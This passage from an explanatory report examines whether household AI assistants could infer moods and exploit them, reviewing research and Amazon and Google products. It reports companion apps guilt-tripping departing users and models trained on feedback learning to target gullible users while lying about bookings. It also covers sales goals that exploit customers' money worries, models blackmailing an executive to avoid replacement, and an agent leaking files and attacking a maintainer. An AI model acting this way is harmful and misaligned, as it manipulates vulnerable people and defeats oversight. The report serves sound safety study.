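These differences are surprisingly large, and the signals may not explain them. In the sensing conversations, the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. It also asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the other conversations. People may have found a more assertive chatbot more persuasive. A better comparison would have used the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate, to test whether sensing the person's own signals added anything.

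The study also did not test whether the chatbot inferred emotions correctly. A pilot showed only that its replies changed. When the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, judges noticed that nearly all its replies adapted to emotion.

Wei and colleagues scheduled the conversations, so the chatbot could adjust how it spoke but not when. None of the experiments described here randomised whether people received a message when low mood, fatigue or loneliness was detected, so they cannot show whether a parent is more likely to accept a meal-kit subscription when exhausted at 9:40 p.m. than on another evening. To find out, researchers would have to wait until a detector flagged exhaustion, then decide at random whether to make the offer that evening or later.

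Health researchers already build systems that time their messages in this way. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) describes Sense2Stop, which detects stress from signals in the body and tries to keep smokers from relapsing, and HeartSteps, which suggests physical activity according to the time, weather and location. Designers of these systems distinguish between being available for a message and being receptive to it. A parent sitting on the sofa at 9:40 p.m. is available, but may be in no mood to listen. Badly timed notifications are a main reason people get annoyed with such systems and abandon them, even when the timing seemed sensible from the data. A seller who timed offers to reach people when they were exhausted would also risk annoying them and driving them away.

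### Pressure at the moment of leaving

Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner in conversation, sometimes act on a person's intention to leave. Many users say goodbye, so the apps do not have to infer this intention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and more often in longer conversations.

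The researchers then tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none. The test covered only new, simulated users and does not show whether the developers intended the manipulation.

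To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral goodbye was slightly different in this experiment.

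| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants "to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

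Replies that promised one more thing kept people longest, by making them curious, and didn't make them want to quit any more than a neutral goodbye did. Needy or controlling replies made people angry, and some stayed just long enough to object. The researchers found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In about three quarters of the conversations they read in which people had sent at least one more message, the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

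This is good evidence that a single sentence can delay people against their stated wishes, though by less than a minute and a half on average. However, the researchers told participants to say goodbye and then told them they could keep chatting, so the participants had not decided to leave. Someone who needed to be elsewhere might react differently. And because every participant received the reply right after a goodbye, the experiment cannot show how much the timing mattered. An offer to say one more thing might hold people's attention just as well in the middle of a chat.

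A household assistant could sometimes infer that a person is about to leave before they say so, for instance when they pick up their keys. The inference would sometimes be wrong, and the assistant would start pleading with someone to stay when they were only tidying the hall.

### From one session to years at home

The chatbot experiments lasted minutes, and participants had no history with the software. A household assistant may speak to the same family every day for years, so its knowledge of them could affect persuasion more or less than these experiments suggest.

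Timing is the strongest reason to expect a larger effect. An experimenter has to deliver the message during the session, whereas an assistant can wait weeks for a good moment. If it also records which offers succeed, it may find that a family tends to say yes on Thursdays after nine, without ever classifying anyone as tired.

Repetition could also add up. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by E points, and a share r of the total shift survives until the next one. The shift just after a conversation then levels off at

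E / (1 − r)

With monthly conversations, E = 10 and r = 0.4, that is about 17 points. If the same fading happened evenly over 30 days, the daily r would be about 0.97, and daily conversations would produce a shift of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. That is impossible, so eventually each conversation must add less than the one before. The experiments do not show when this happens, and multiplying a one-off result by the number of days in a year would be meaningless.

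Trust may also grow over time. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions, though no more than they trusted a virtual version of it. It also cites healthcare studies in which people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's, and another study that found no difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker. De Freitas and colleagues tested much shorter relationships and found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Curiosity may not depend on a relationship, but guilt probably does, so a plea from a device that has read bedtime stories to the children could be harder to ignore than one from an unfamiliar chatbot.

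Repetition and trust would also help an assistant that knew nothing about the family's moods, so a household assistant could become very persuasive over the years without mental-state inference contributing much. The inference could make the most difference in timing, but the experimental evidence for that is the weakest.

Habituation has the opposite effect. For a few evenings, people may ask what the "one more thing" is, then learn that it is never important, as already happens with frequent notifications.

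Suspicion is harder to predict. Telling people about the tactic has had little effect in short experiments. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* includes a pilot with 565 people in which a pop-up warning did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of targeted advertisements. In the 2024 experiments by Matz and colleagues, matching advertisements to personality worked about as well when people knew that an AI had written them for different personalities. After Wei and colleagues disclosed the sensing, participants rated the chatbot lower, but their opinions still moved towards its position about as much as before. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the order of the conversations could also explain the lower ratings. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

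People may learn more from bad experiences than from warnings. After the companion experiment, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot had been "clingy" and "possessive". A family that notices similar behavior in its smart speaker can unplug it, although this is harder if the speaker also controls the heating.

Wrong inferences about a person can make a personalised message less persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one. The mistargeted appeals probably did worse because people lose interest in a message that seems meant for somebody else.

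If an assistant is right with probability p, gains g from a correct guess and loses l from a wrong one, its average gain over a generic message is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

Suppose that a wrong guess loses as much as a correct one gains (g = l), and that the assistant guesses correctly 61% of the time, the highest accuracy Cögendez and colleagues reached when they sorted people into three groups on a personality trait. The average gain is then 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 of the gain from always guessing correctly. If a wrong guess loses twice as much as a correct one gains, personalising does worse than sending everyone the same message. An assistant can reduce these losses by sending a generic message whenever it is unsure, but then it personalises fewer messages.

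## Simulations in which models exploit or threaten users

A household assistant could become manipulative without anyone planning it. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, the kind of reward-based trial and error that Fan and colleagues used to predict questionnaire scores. If the reward is users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, training strengthens whatever wins approval, whether good advice or flattery. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) says that many developers retrain their models on successive batches of user feedback, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as a sign of the risks.

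### Learning whom to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on user feedback could push a model toward manipulation. Training on real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable, so language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. From every 160 conversations, they took the ten highest rated as examples to imitate and the ten lowest rated as examples to avoid, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

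| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | A flight, room, table or ticket, when the booking tool always failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or discourage it |
| Action advice | Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
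| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work to sell for gambling money. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, as if from the assistant's memory. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

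Those notes made it almost obvious which users were susceptible, so the researchers tried other signals, with equal numbers of susceptible users and others. In one version, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the susceptible users faster than it had when the notes described them as gullible, perhaps because that word had prompted some caution. In another version, there were no notes and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A model can therefore target vulnerable people by using any detail that tends to go with approval of bad advice, even if it has no category for vulnerability.

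### Why the reward favours targeting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give these ratings:

| | Safe reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible user | 4 | 9 |
| Other user | 8 | 2 |

If 2% of users are susceptible, the average ratings are:

always safe: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92

always harmful: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

harmful to susceptible users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

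A model that treats everyone alike cannot reach a reward of 8.02. That is only 0.10 more than it would get by always being safe, but training pushes towards any higher reward, and the developer would see a slight rise in customer satisfaction.

The model must also be fairly sure whom it is talking to. If q is the probability that a user is susceptible, a harmful reply earns more on average when

9q + 2(1 − q) > 4q + 8(1 − q)

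which means that q must exceed 6/11, or about 55%. When half of all users are susceptible, a weak clue is enough. When 2% are, the clue has to be about 59 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. The notes on gullibility could meet that standard because the researchers had them written to match the type of user. A detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity could not. Its flags are only four times as common among susceptible people, so a flagged user would have less than an 8% chance of being susceptible.

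The 2% result therefore shows the effect of training with a nearly perfect signal. Inferences from household sensors are much noisier, which would weaken the pressure on a model to target a small minority. The pressure would weaken less for sales offers, where a wrong guess matters little, than for encouragement to drink, which most people would rate badly.

Testing the model's average behaviour can easily miss such targeting. Somebody who read 100 random conversations would find two harmful ones on average, but none 13% of the time. Standard benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the targeting, because their questions usually lack the cues that trigger the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than it had before training.

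### Safety training and judges

Mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. GPT-4o-mini often kept these conversations, although its instructions described hiding errors as deception. In the therapy setting, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned to behave badly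 from the remaining borderline ones.

More recent work has found a similar weakness in character training, which teaches a model to follow a written constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b this training, with rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The share of such requests that the original model answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and by step 120 they had caught up with the original.

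The character-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with reasoning that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Similarly, Williams and colleagues had found that their therapy model, when asked to reason before replying, almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who reads a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions could therefore see apparent concern for the user instead.

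### Later tests of targeting

The closest replication is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026). They trained 11 models on the therapy, advice and political settings, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, and measured how much worse each model treated the susceptible ones. Larger models targeted susceptible users less in the therapy setting (the correlation between size and targeting was −0.84), but more in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) settings.

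To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. The pattern came close to reversing only after they told the model it was a therapist, described the susceptible users as vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem more careful when told plainly that somebody is vulnerable, but also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. This is worrying for use in homes, where vulnerability is more likely to show in how people talk than in a label. However, the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters and most are several years old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

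In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. They did not study targeting. Harmful content such as disinformation increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, though some increases were small. One model misrepresented products in 2.3% of its sales pitches before training and 2.6% afterwards. Real people preferred that model's trained version in 56% of 925 comparisons, so what it learned from simulated customers carried over to human ones, though not by much.

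A simulated user's reactions can depend on which model plays the user. In *MIMESIS* (2026), which covers the training of AI agents on simulated users, scores on a persuasion task ranged from 45 to 69 when GPT-5.6 played the user. When Claude Opus 5 played the user, every score was zero, perhaps because it would not cooperate. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing simulators for largely overlooking the psychological mechanisms behind people's behaviour. The training studies therefore show that models learn to exploit susceptible users who reward it, but not how many real people would reward it.

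*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations, which continued for more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest. They also lasted longer after a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. The messages may not be the cause, because people who are already attached to a chatbot may both prompt them and stay longer. A model rewarded for time spent talking could still learn to produce such messages.

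A company can also cause a model to target customers' vulnerabilities by giving it a sales goal, without training it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise have recommended. The basic instruction did not mention vulnerability. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the goal, but when given the goal, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

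Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries in this way. To isolate the effect, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was tight with otherwise identical ones who said it was not an issue. The sales goal raised the share of Gemini 3.6 Flash's replies that used the customer's situation as leverage, and the increase was 21.6 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money. Two OpenAI models did not target vulnerable customers, and one of them, GPT-6.1-sol, pursued the sales goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Developers can evidently prevent this behaviour, at least in single replies to invented customers who state their problem outright.

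Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether customers would follow the advice, but they cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Training on approval is unlikely to produce threats, since few people would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that threatened them. Researchers have seen coercion in a different kind of simulation, where a person obstructs a model's goal or plans to replace the model. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in 2025.

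Each model played an email agent at a fictional company. Its goal was to serve American interests, and it could send messages without approval. It could learn from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. The emails also implied that others had already failed to change his mind and that nobody who could overrule him was reachable. Nothing in the instructions suggested blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, Qwen3-235B in 9% and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

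Anthropic then varied the scenario to find the cause. When the replacement had the same goals as the model, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. When there was neither a planned replacement nor a conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone, although they could still read about the affair. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

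Anthropic deliberately removed the alternatives to blackmail, so these percentages do not predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. Models may also have treated the scenario as a test. When asked to consider whether it was a test before acting, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test.

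Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published the following year, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. It attributes the earlier failures mainly to safety training that consisted largely of chat, with no practice in using tools such as email. Training an earlier model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about values and ethics to the examples lowered it to 3%. Training on advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own worked equally well, with far less data.

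A perfect score may partly reflect models recognising the test. Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from six developers. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In some runs it helped him mislead investors. In another, it sent information from his files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, but it means that an assistant may disclose what it knows about a user it judges to be doing wrong. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for such failures, so they caution against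 reading much into how often each model failed.

They also describe a real attempt at coercion by an autonomous AI agent. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### What would have to carry over to a home

None of these researchers reports a household assistant blackmailing anyone, and several conditions would have to be met at once for that to happen. The easiest to meet is access to secrets. Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) describes how people already let AI agents organise their emails and texts, and an assistant at home may also hear arguments and phone calls.

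But in Anthropic's tests, knowing a secret was not enough to lead a model to threaten someone. A home assistant would also need something at stake, which could arise from ordinary events. Suppose a provider tells its assistant to keep customers subscribed, and a father who is hiding gambling debts from his wife plans to switch to a rival's system. The assistant then faces both replacement and a conflict between its goal and his. It would still have to be able to send messages without approval, and its training would have to leave it prone to threaten him when it could offer a discount instead. The father would also have to believe the threat and have no easy way out, such as unplugging the device or telling his wife himself. A partner could use the devices to control someone even if the assistant had no such motive.

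Inferring people's states of mind would probably help less with blackmail than with targeted sales, because a blackmailer needs a fact that the victim wants to hide, while a seller can profit from guesses that are often wrong. If an assistant inferred from a week of requests that a family was 67% likely to be in debt, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it had no debt to reveal. The assistant would get much better leverage by simply reading a message from the bank about the debt.

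## What household products on sale detect and what they do with it

Companies publish a good deal about what their household devices sense, because sensing is a selling point. Their documents can settle whether a kitchen speaker has a camera, but the presence of a camera is little evidence of what the company does with the video. Even if the video could reveal that someone has been crying, the company might not run software that looks for this, or might run it without using the result to choose an offer. Each of these steps therefore needs its own evidence.

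### Amazon's speakers and displays

In September 2025, Amazon introduced four Echo devices with a sensor system called Omnisense. Amazon says the system uses sound, ultrasound, an accelerometer, Wi-Fi radar and Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI), plus a 13-megapixel camera on the Echo Show displays. CSI is a record of how walls, furniture and bodies distort a Wi-Fi signal on its way to the device.

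In Amazon's examples, Alexa can start an evening routine when it recognises a particular person, greet someone who walks up to the display, or warn that the garage door is unlocked after 10 p.m. Dell's retail listing, *Alexa+ is free with Prime*, adds routines that start when somebody is present or the temperature changes. Google has used ultrasound in its Nest devices to sense how close people are and adjust the display, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echos can now detect if you’re in the room*. These features respond to who is in the room and what is happening there. Amazon's Omnisense announcement does not mention mood.

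Sleep is closer to a state of mind. People who connect an Oura ring, which tracks sleep, can let Alexa suggest a workout or remind them when their best bedtime is near. In October 2026, Amazon announced the Echo Time, a $199.99 alarm clock without a camera. *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see* (Popa, 2026) reports that the clock senses breathing by ultrasound and can wake its owner within a window of 10 to 60 minutes around the set alarm. The owner has to switch on the sleep sensing.

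An assistant would need roughly this information to infer that a parent has slept badly for three nights. Amazon presents the information as a way to time the alarm. It could also be used to time a meal-kit offer without an extra sensor, though Amazon has not described such a feature.

The Echo Studio with Home Camera went on sale the same day for $249.99. *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera* (Kerns, 2026) points out that the camera is the only hardware difference from the 2025 model. Amazon still sells the version without a camera for $30 less. Amazon (2026) says Alexa can explain the rules of a board game someone holds up, recognise a cereal box and help reorder the cereal, or show the owner the room while they are away. A light or other visual indicator shows when the camera is streaming to the cloud. The cereal example connects a camera directly to a sale,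 but the customer starts the exchange by showing Alexa the box.

Only one product in the October range, the new Photo Frame, comes with a claim about anything like emotion. Alexa chooses its pictures "based on faces, time, and sentiment". "Sentiment" could mean smiling faces, cheerful captions or something else, but it describes the photographs, some perhaps years old, not the person looking at the frame.

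### Conversations that lead to recommendations

Amazon is more explicit about using conversations to sell. In May 2026 it replaced its shopping assistant Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon says combines a customer's preferences and shopping history with conversations from Amazon.com and Alexa. According to the help page *About Alexa for Shopping*, Alexa remembers conversations from Echo speakers and Fire TV, among other places. A vice president told Axios, in *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), that the company wants customers' shopping conversations to carry over from one device to another.

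A family's conversations with the kitchen speaker can therefore affect what Amazon recommends on a phone. According to Amazon, customers can see and edit the details behind their recommendations on a page called About You, or ask "What do you know about me?" These controls work best for simple preferences, such as oat milk. A note that a household "cooks on a tight budget" would also count as a shopping preference, though it comes close to an inference about money trouble. A language model that can consult old conversations could also respond to signs of distress in them without saving a note that the customer could find and delete.

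Amazon's Bee wearables collect far more conversation than a speaker that waits for a wake word. Amazon bought Bee in 2025 and in October 2026 announced the Frontier, a $75 wristband, and the Eclipse, a $100 card that attaches to a phone. The Frontier went on sale immediately, but Amazon gave no date for the Eclipse, as Rao (2026) reports in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*.

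When switched on, a Bee listens to conversations and calls and summarises them. It can also pick out recurring themes and recommend goals and actions, according to *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations* (Dotson, 2026). Users can connect it to their email, calendar and Apple health data, and now to Alexa+ and Amazon.com, which can lead to shopping recommendations based on things they have mentioned.

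A recurring theme is already a kind of inference. If a couple argues about money on four evenings, Bee could reasonably list "household finances" as a theme, which would be useful to a lender. Amazon has not said that Bee passes such themes to advertisers. It says that Bee deletes audio after processing it and that customers can delete transcripts and summaries at any time. Deleting the audio removes the tone of voice but leaves the words, which often state the problem outright. It also does little to protect a friend who came round to talk about her divorce, because the wearer controls the device.

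### Google's cameras and speakers

Google began replacing its older Assistant with Gemini for Home in October 2025. According to Google, the new assistant works on every Google Home and Nest speaker and display released since 2016. A speaker bought ten years ago can therefore get a much more capable model while keeping the same microphone, a change that an inventory of sensors would not show.

Google's home cameras can recognise familiar faces, and *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense* (Hall, June 2026) reported that they would soon use clothing as well. For subscribers to the more expensive plan, Gemini also turns clips into written summaries. The review *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* describes the daily summary as a usually dull list of people entering rooms and dropping off packages. At the time of the review, Gemini received only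 clips of events, without sound, so it could not search for an argument the camera had recorded.

Such a list contains no emotion labels, but it could still show that an elderly man has had no visitors for three weeks. That is evidence that he is isolated, but not that he feels lonely.

### Responding to tone of voice

Google says more explicitly that its software tries to read emotion, through what it calls "affective dialog." Gemini's live audio models take in the sound of a voice instead of a transcript. Bapna and Sainath (2025) announced in *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* that the model would respond to the user's tone, because the same words spoken differently can lead to very different conversations.

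Developers turn the feature on with a single setting. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says the model then "attempts to understand and respond" based on tone and emotional expression. The setting changes how the model replies, but Google does not describe it as giving the developer a label such as "annoyed", so there may be no separate record of the inference for a user to inspect or correct. The availability of the setting is also not evidence that the inference is right, and the general audio models in the benchmark tests relied heavily on words.

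It is surprisingly hard to establish which current models do this:

| Model | What Google has published about tone |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio (2025) | Developers can switch affective dialog on |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March 2026) | Better at adjusting to frustration or confusion, but the affective dialog setting is "not yet supported" |
| Gemini 3.8 Live (September 2026) | The instructions for the setting do not apply to this model |

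The two statements about the 3.1 model come from *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Wu and Ding, 2026) and the developer page *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*. Both could be true, because a model that takes in sound can react to a frustrated voice whether or not developers have a setting for it.

The evidence does not show whether the 3.8 model supports affective dialog. Google Cloud states that another feature, which lets the model stay silent when nobody is addressing it, is built in, but does not say the same of affective dialog. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* still explains the affective dialog setting without specifying which current models accept it, and Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* advertises the 3.8 models without any claim about emotion. Google may have built the feature in, dropped it, or not updated all its pages.

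Google offers Gemini Live, its free-flowing voice conversation feature, on its home speakers, and Wu and Ding write that the 3.1 model ran Gemini Live. This does not establish which model a particular speaker uses now, or whether the speaker adapts to the user's tone.

The next table sets what each product's data might reveal beside what the company says it detects.

| Product | Data | What the data might reveal | What the company says it detects | What it says it does with this |
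|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Show with Omnisense | Video, sound, ultrasound, Wi-Fi signals | Distress, changes in routine | Presence and identity | Greets people, starts routines, sends alerts |
| Echo Studio with Home Camera | Video, sound | Distress | Objects held up to it | Answers questions, helps reorder |
| Echo Time | Breathing | Tiredness | Sleep | Times the alarm |
| Bee | Conversations, calendar, health data | Worries, plans, conflicts | Recurring themes | Suggests goals, informs shopping recommendations |
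| Google home cameras | Video | Isolation | People, familiar faces, events | Sends alerts and summaries |
| Gemini 2.5 with affective dialog | Voice | Emotion | Tone and emotional expression | Adapts its reply |

Only the last row includes a company claim about emotion, and shopping appears only for the Echo Studio and Bee. Nothing in the table combines emotion with shopping.

### Household robots

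A robot can collect the same data in rooms where few people would put a speaker. Robot vacuums with cameras have been on sale for years. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers labelling images from development versions of iRobot's Roomba had posted some of them on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot said the robots were not consumer models and that the people recorded had agreed to share data.

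The company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid home robot, NEO, in October 2025. When NEO can't do a chore, the owner can let a remote operator control it and see through its cameras. The operator may then notice that the owner looks miserable. Neither example shows that a robot maker infers moods or uses them to sell things.

### Amazon's discontinued tone tracker

Amazon's Halo wristband, introduced in 2020, had an optional feature called Tone, which analysed the wearer's voice for energy and positivity and reported the results in an app. Amazon said the analysis took place on the wearer's phone, which then deleted the speech samples. The company presented the results as a way to improve communication, not as a sales tool.

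Amazon discontinued the Halo line in 2023, after it had "failed to make much of an impact", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). We can't infer from this whether customers disliked the tone feature in particular. But Halo shows that a large company was willing to put emotion inference into a consumer product when the models were much weaker than they are now.

### What patents can and cannot show

Amazon and Google have both patented ideas that are more intrusive than the products above. An Amazon patent granted in 2018 describes detecting a user's physical and emotional condition from their voice. In its best-known example, a woman coughs while talking to the assistant, which suggests a recipe for chicken soup and then offers to order cough drops.

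Consumer Watchdog's *Home Invasion*, an advocacy group's review of patent filings, describes a Google application for a home robot that gathers sounds and images, which software could use to judge people's age, style and mood. A Google patent from 2015 describes advertising holidays to people whose heart rate suggests stress.

The group also found an Amazon patent application for a device that listens for words such as "love", "bought" and "hate". The device could record what the speaker says next, extract the thing they liked, bought or disliked, and send only that keyword to Amazon. Amazon might then keep a promise not to store background conversation and still learn that a particular speaker loves to ski.

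Consumer Watchdog concedes that a patent application does not mean a company will build the invention. Companies file many applications, partly to keep rivals from using an idea. Google has said that people should not infer future products from its filings, and Amazon has described its own as exploring possibilities. Amazon has also said that it does not use voice recordings to target advertising. The filings show that employees worked out how to sell to people by inferring their state, but someone has to test the products to learn whether a company does this.

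### Testing for advertising from outside

The best-known test of this kind is *Your Echos Are Heard*, by Iqbal and colleagues (2022). They created new Amazon accounts and assigned nine of them different interests, such as fashion, pets or wine. On each of the nine, they installed and talked to up to 50 popular third-party Alexa add-ons related to that interest, which they did not do on a control account. They then used the accounts to visit websites that auction advertising space as a page loads, and recorded how much advertisers bid.

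Advertisers bid as much as 30 times more for the accounts with interests than for the control account. The researchers had made the accounts for the experiment, so ordinary browsing could not explain the difference. They concluded that Amazon used Echo interactions to infer interests and target advertisements on its own devices and elsewhere on the web. They also inferred that Amazon shared interaction data with up to 41 advertising partners, based on how those companies matched their cookies with Amazon's.

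Amazon rejected much of this as speculation and said it did not share Alexa requests with advertising networks. It acknowledged that ordering paper towels or playing a song through Alexa could affect the advertisements people see, as doing so on its website could. The higher bids are good evidence that using an Echo affected advertising, but weaker evidence that Amazon shared the requests with anyone. The figure of 30 is a maximum, so the typical effect was smaller.

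The experiment varied the requests made from each account, and nothing in it depended on anyone's feelings. Advertisers could have learned everything they needed from the list of add-ons. The experiment also predates Alexa+, whose longer conversations contain far more than the name of an add-on.

### Advertising based on AI conversations

Some companies now disclose the kind of data use that Iqbal and colleagues had to infer. In October 2025, Meta said it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change would take effect on 16 December, but not initially in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not target advertisements using conversations about certain sensitive topics, including health, religion, politics and sexual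 orientation.

That list covers temporary vulnerabilities poorly. Depression is a health topic, but exhaustion, a recent break-up or an empty bank account may not be. The policy would protect a parent who mentions insomnia only if Meta's software classified the remark as health-related.

Google's position depends on the product and the kind of data. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a notice in which Google says Gemini Apps chats "are not being used to show you ads" and promises to tell users if this changes. But Google says it may use the text of people's interactions with a voice assistant for advertising, as BGR's *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More* points out. For its Nest home products, Google promised in 2019 to keep audio recordings, video and sensor readings separate from advertising. Under those terms, Google would not use the sound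 of a tired voice for advertising, but it might use the text if the person said "I'm exhausted."

In 2025, Amazon announced plans to bring advertising to Alexa+, according to *Google's Gemini for Home takes aim at Alexa*, by the market research firm EMARKETER. A company whose assistant both recommends products and carries advertising has an obvious reason to learn when people say yes, but that is not evidence that Amazon does so.

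### Investigations of stored recordings

Regulators can demand internal records that outside researchers never see. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and failed to delete every copy of the written transcripts when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The commission separately alleged that Ring, Amazon's camera company, had given employees and contractors far too much access to customers' videos. The commission said one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Amazon denied breaking the law in either case, and both cases ended in settlements without a trial.

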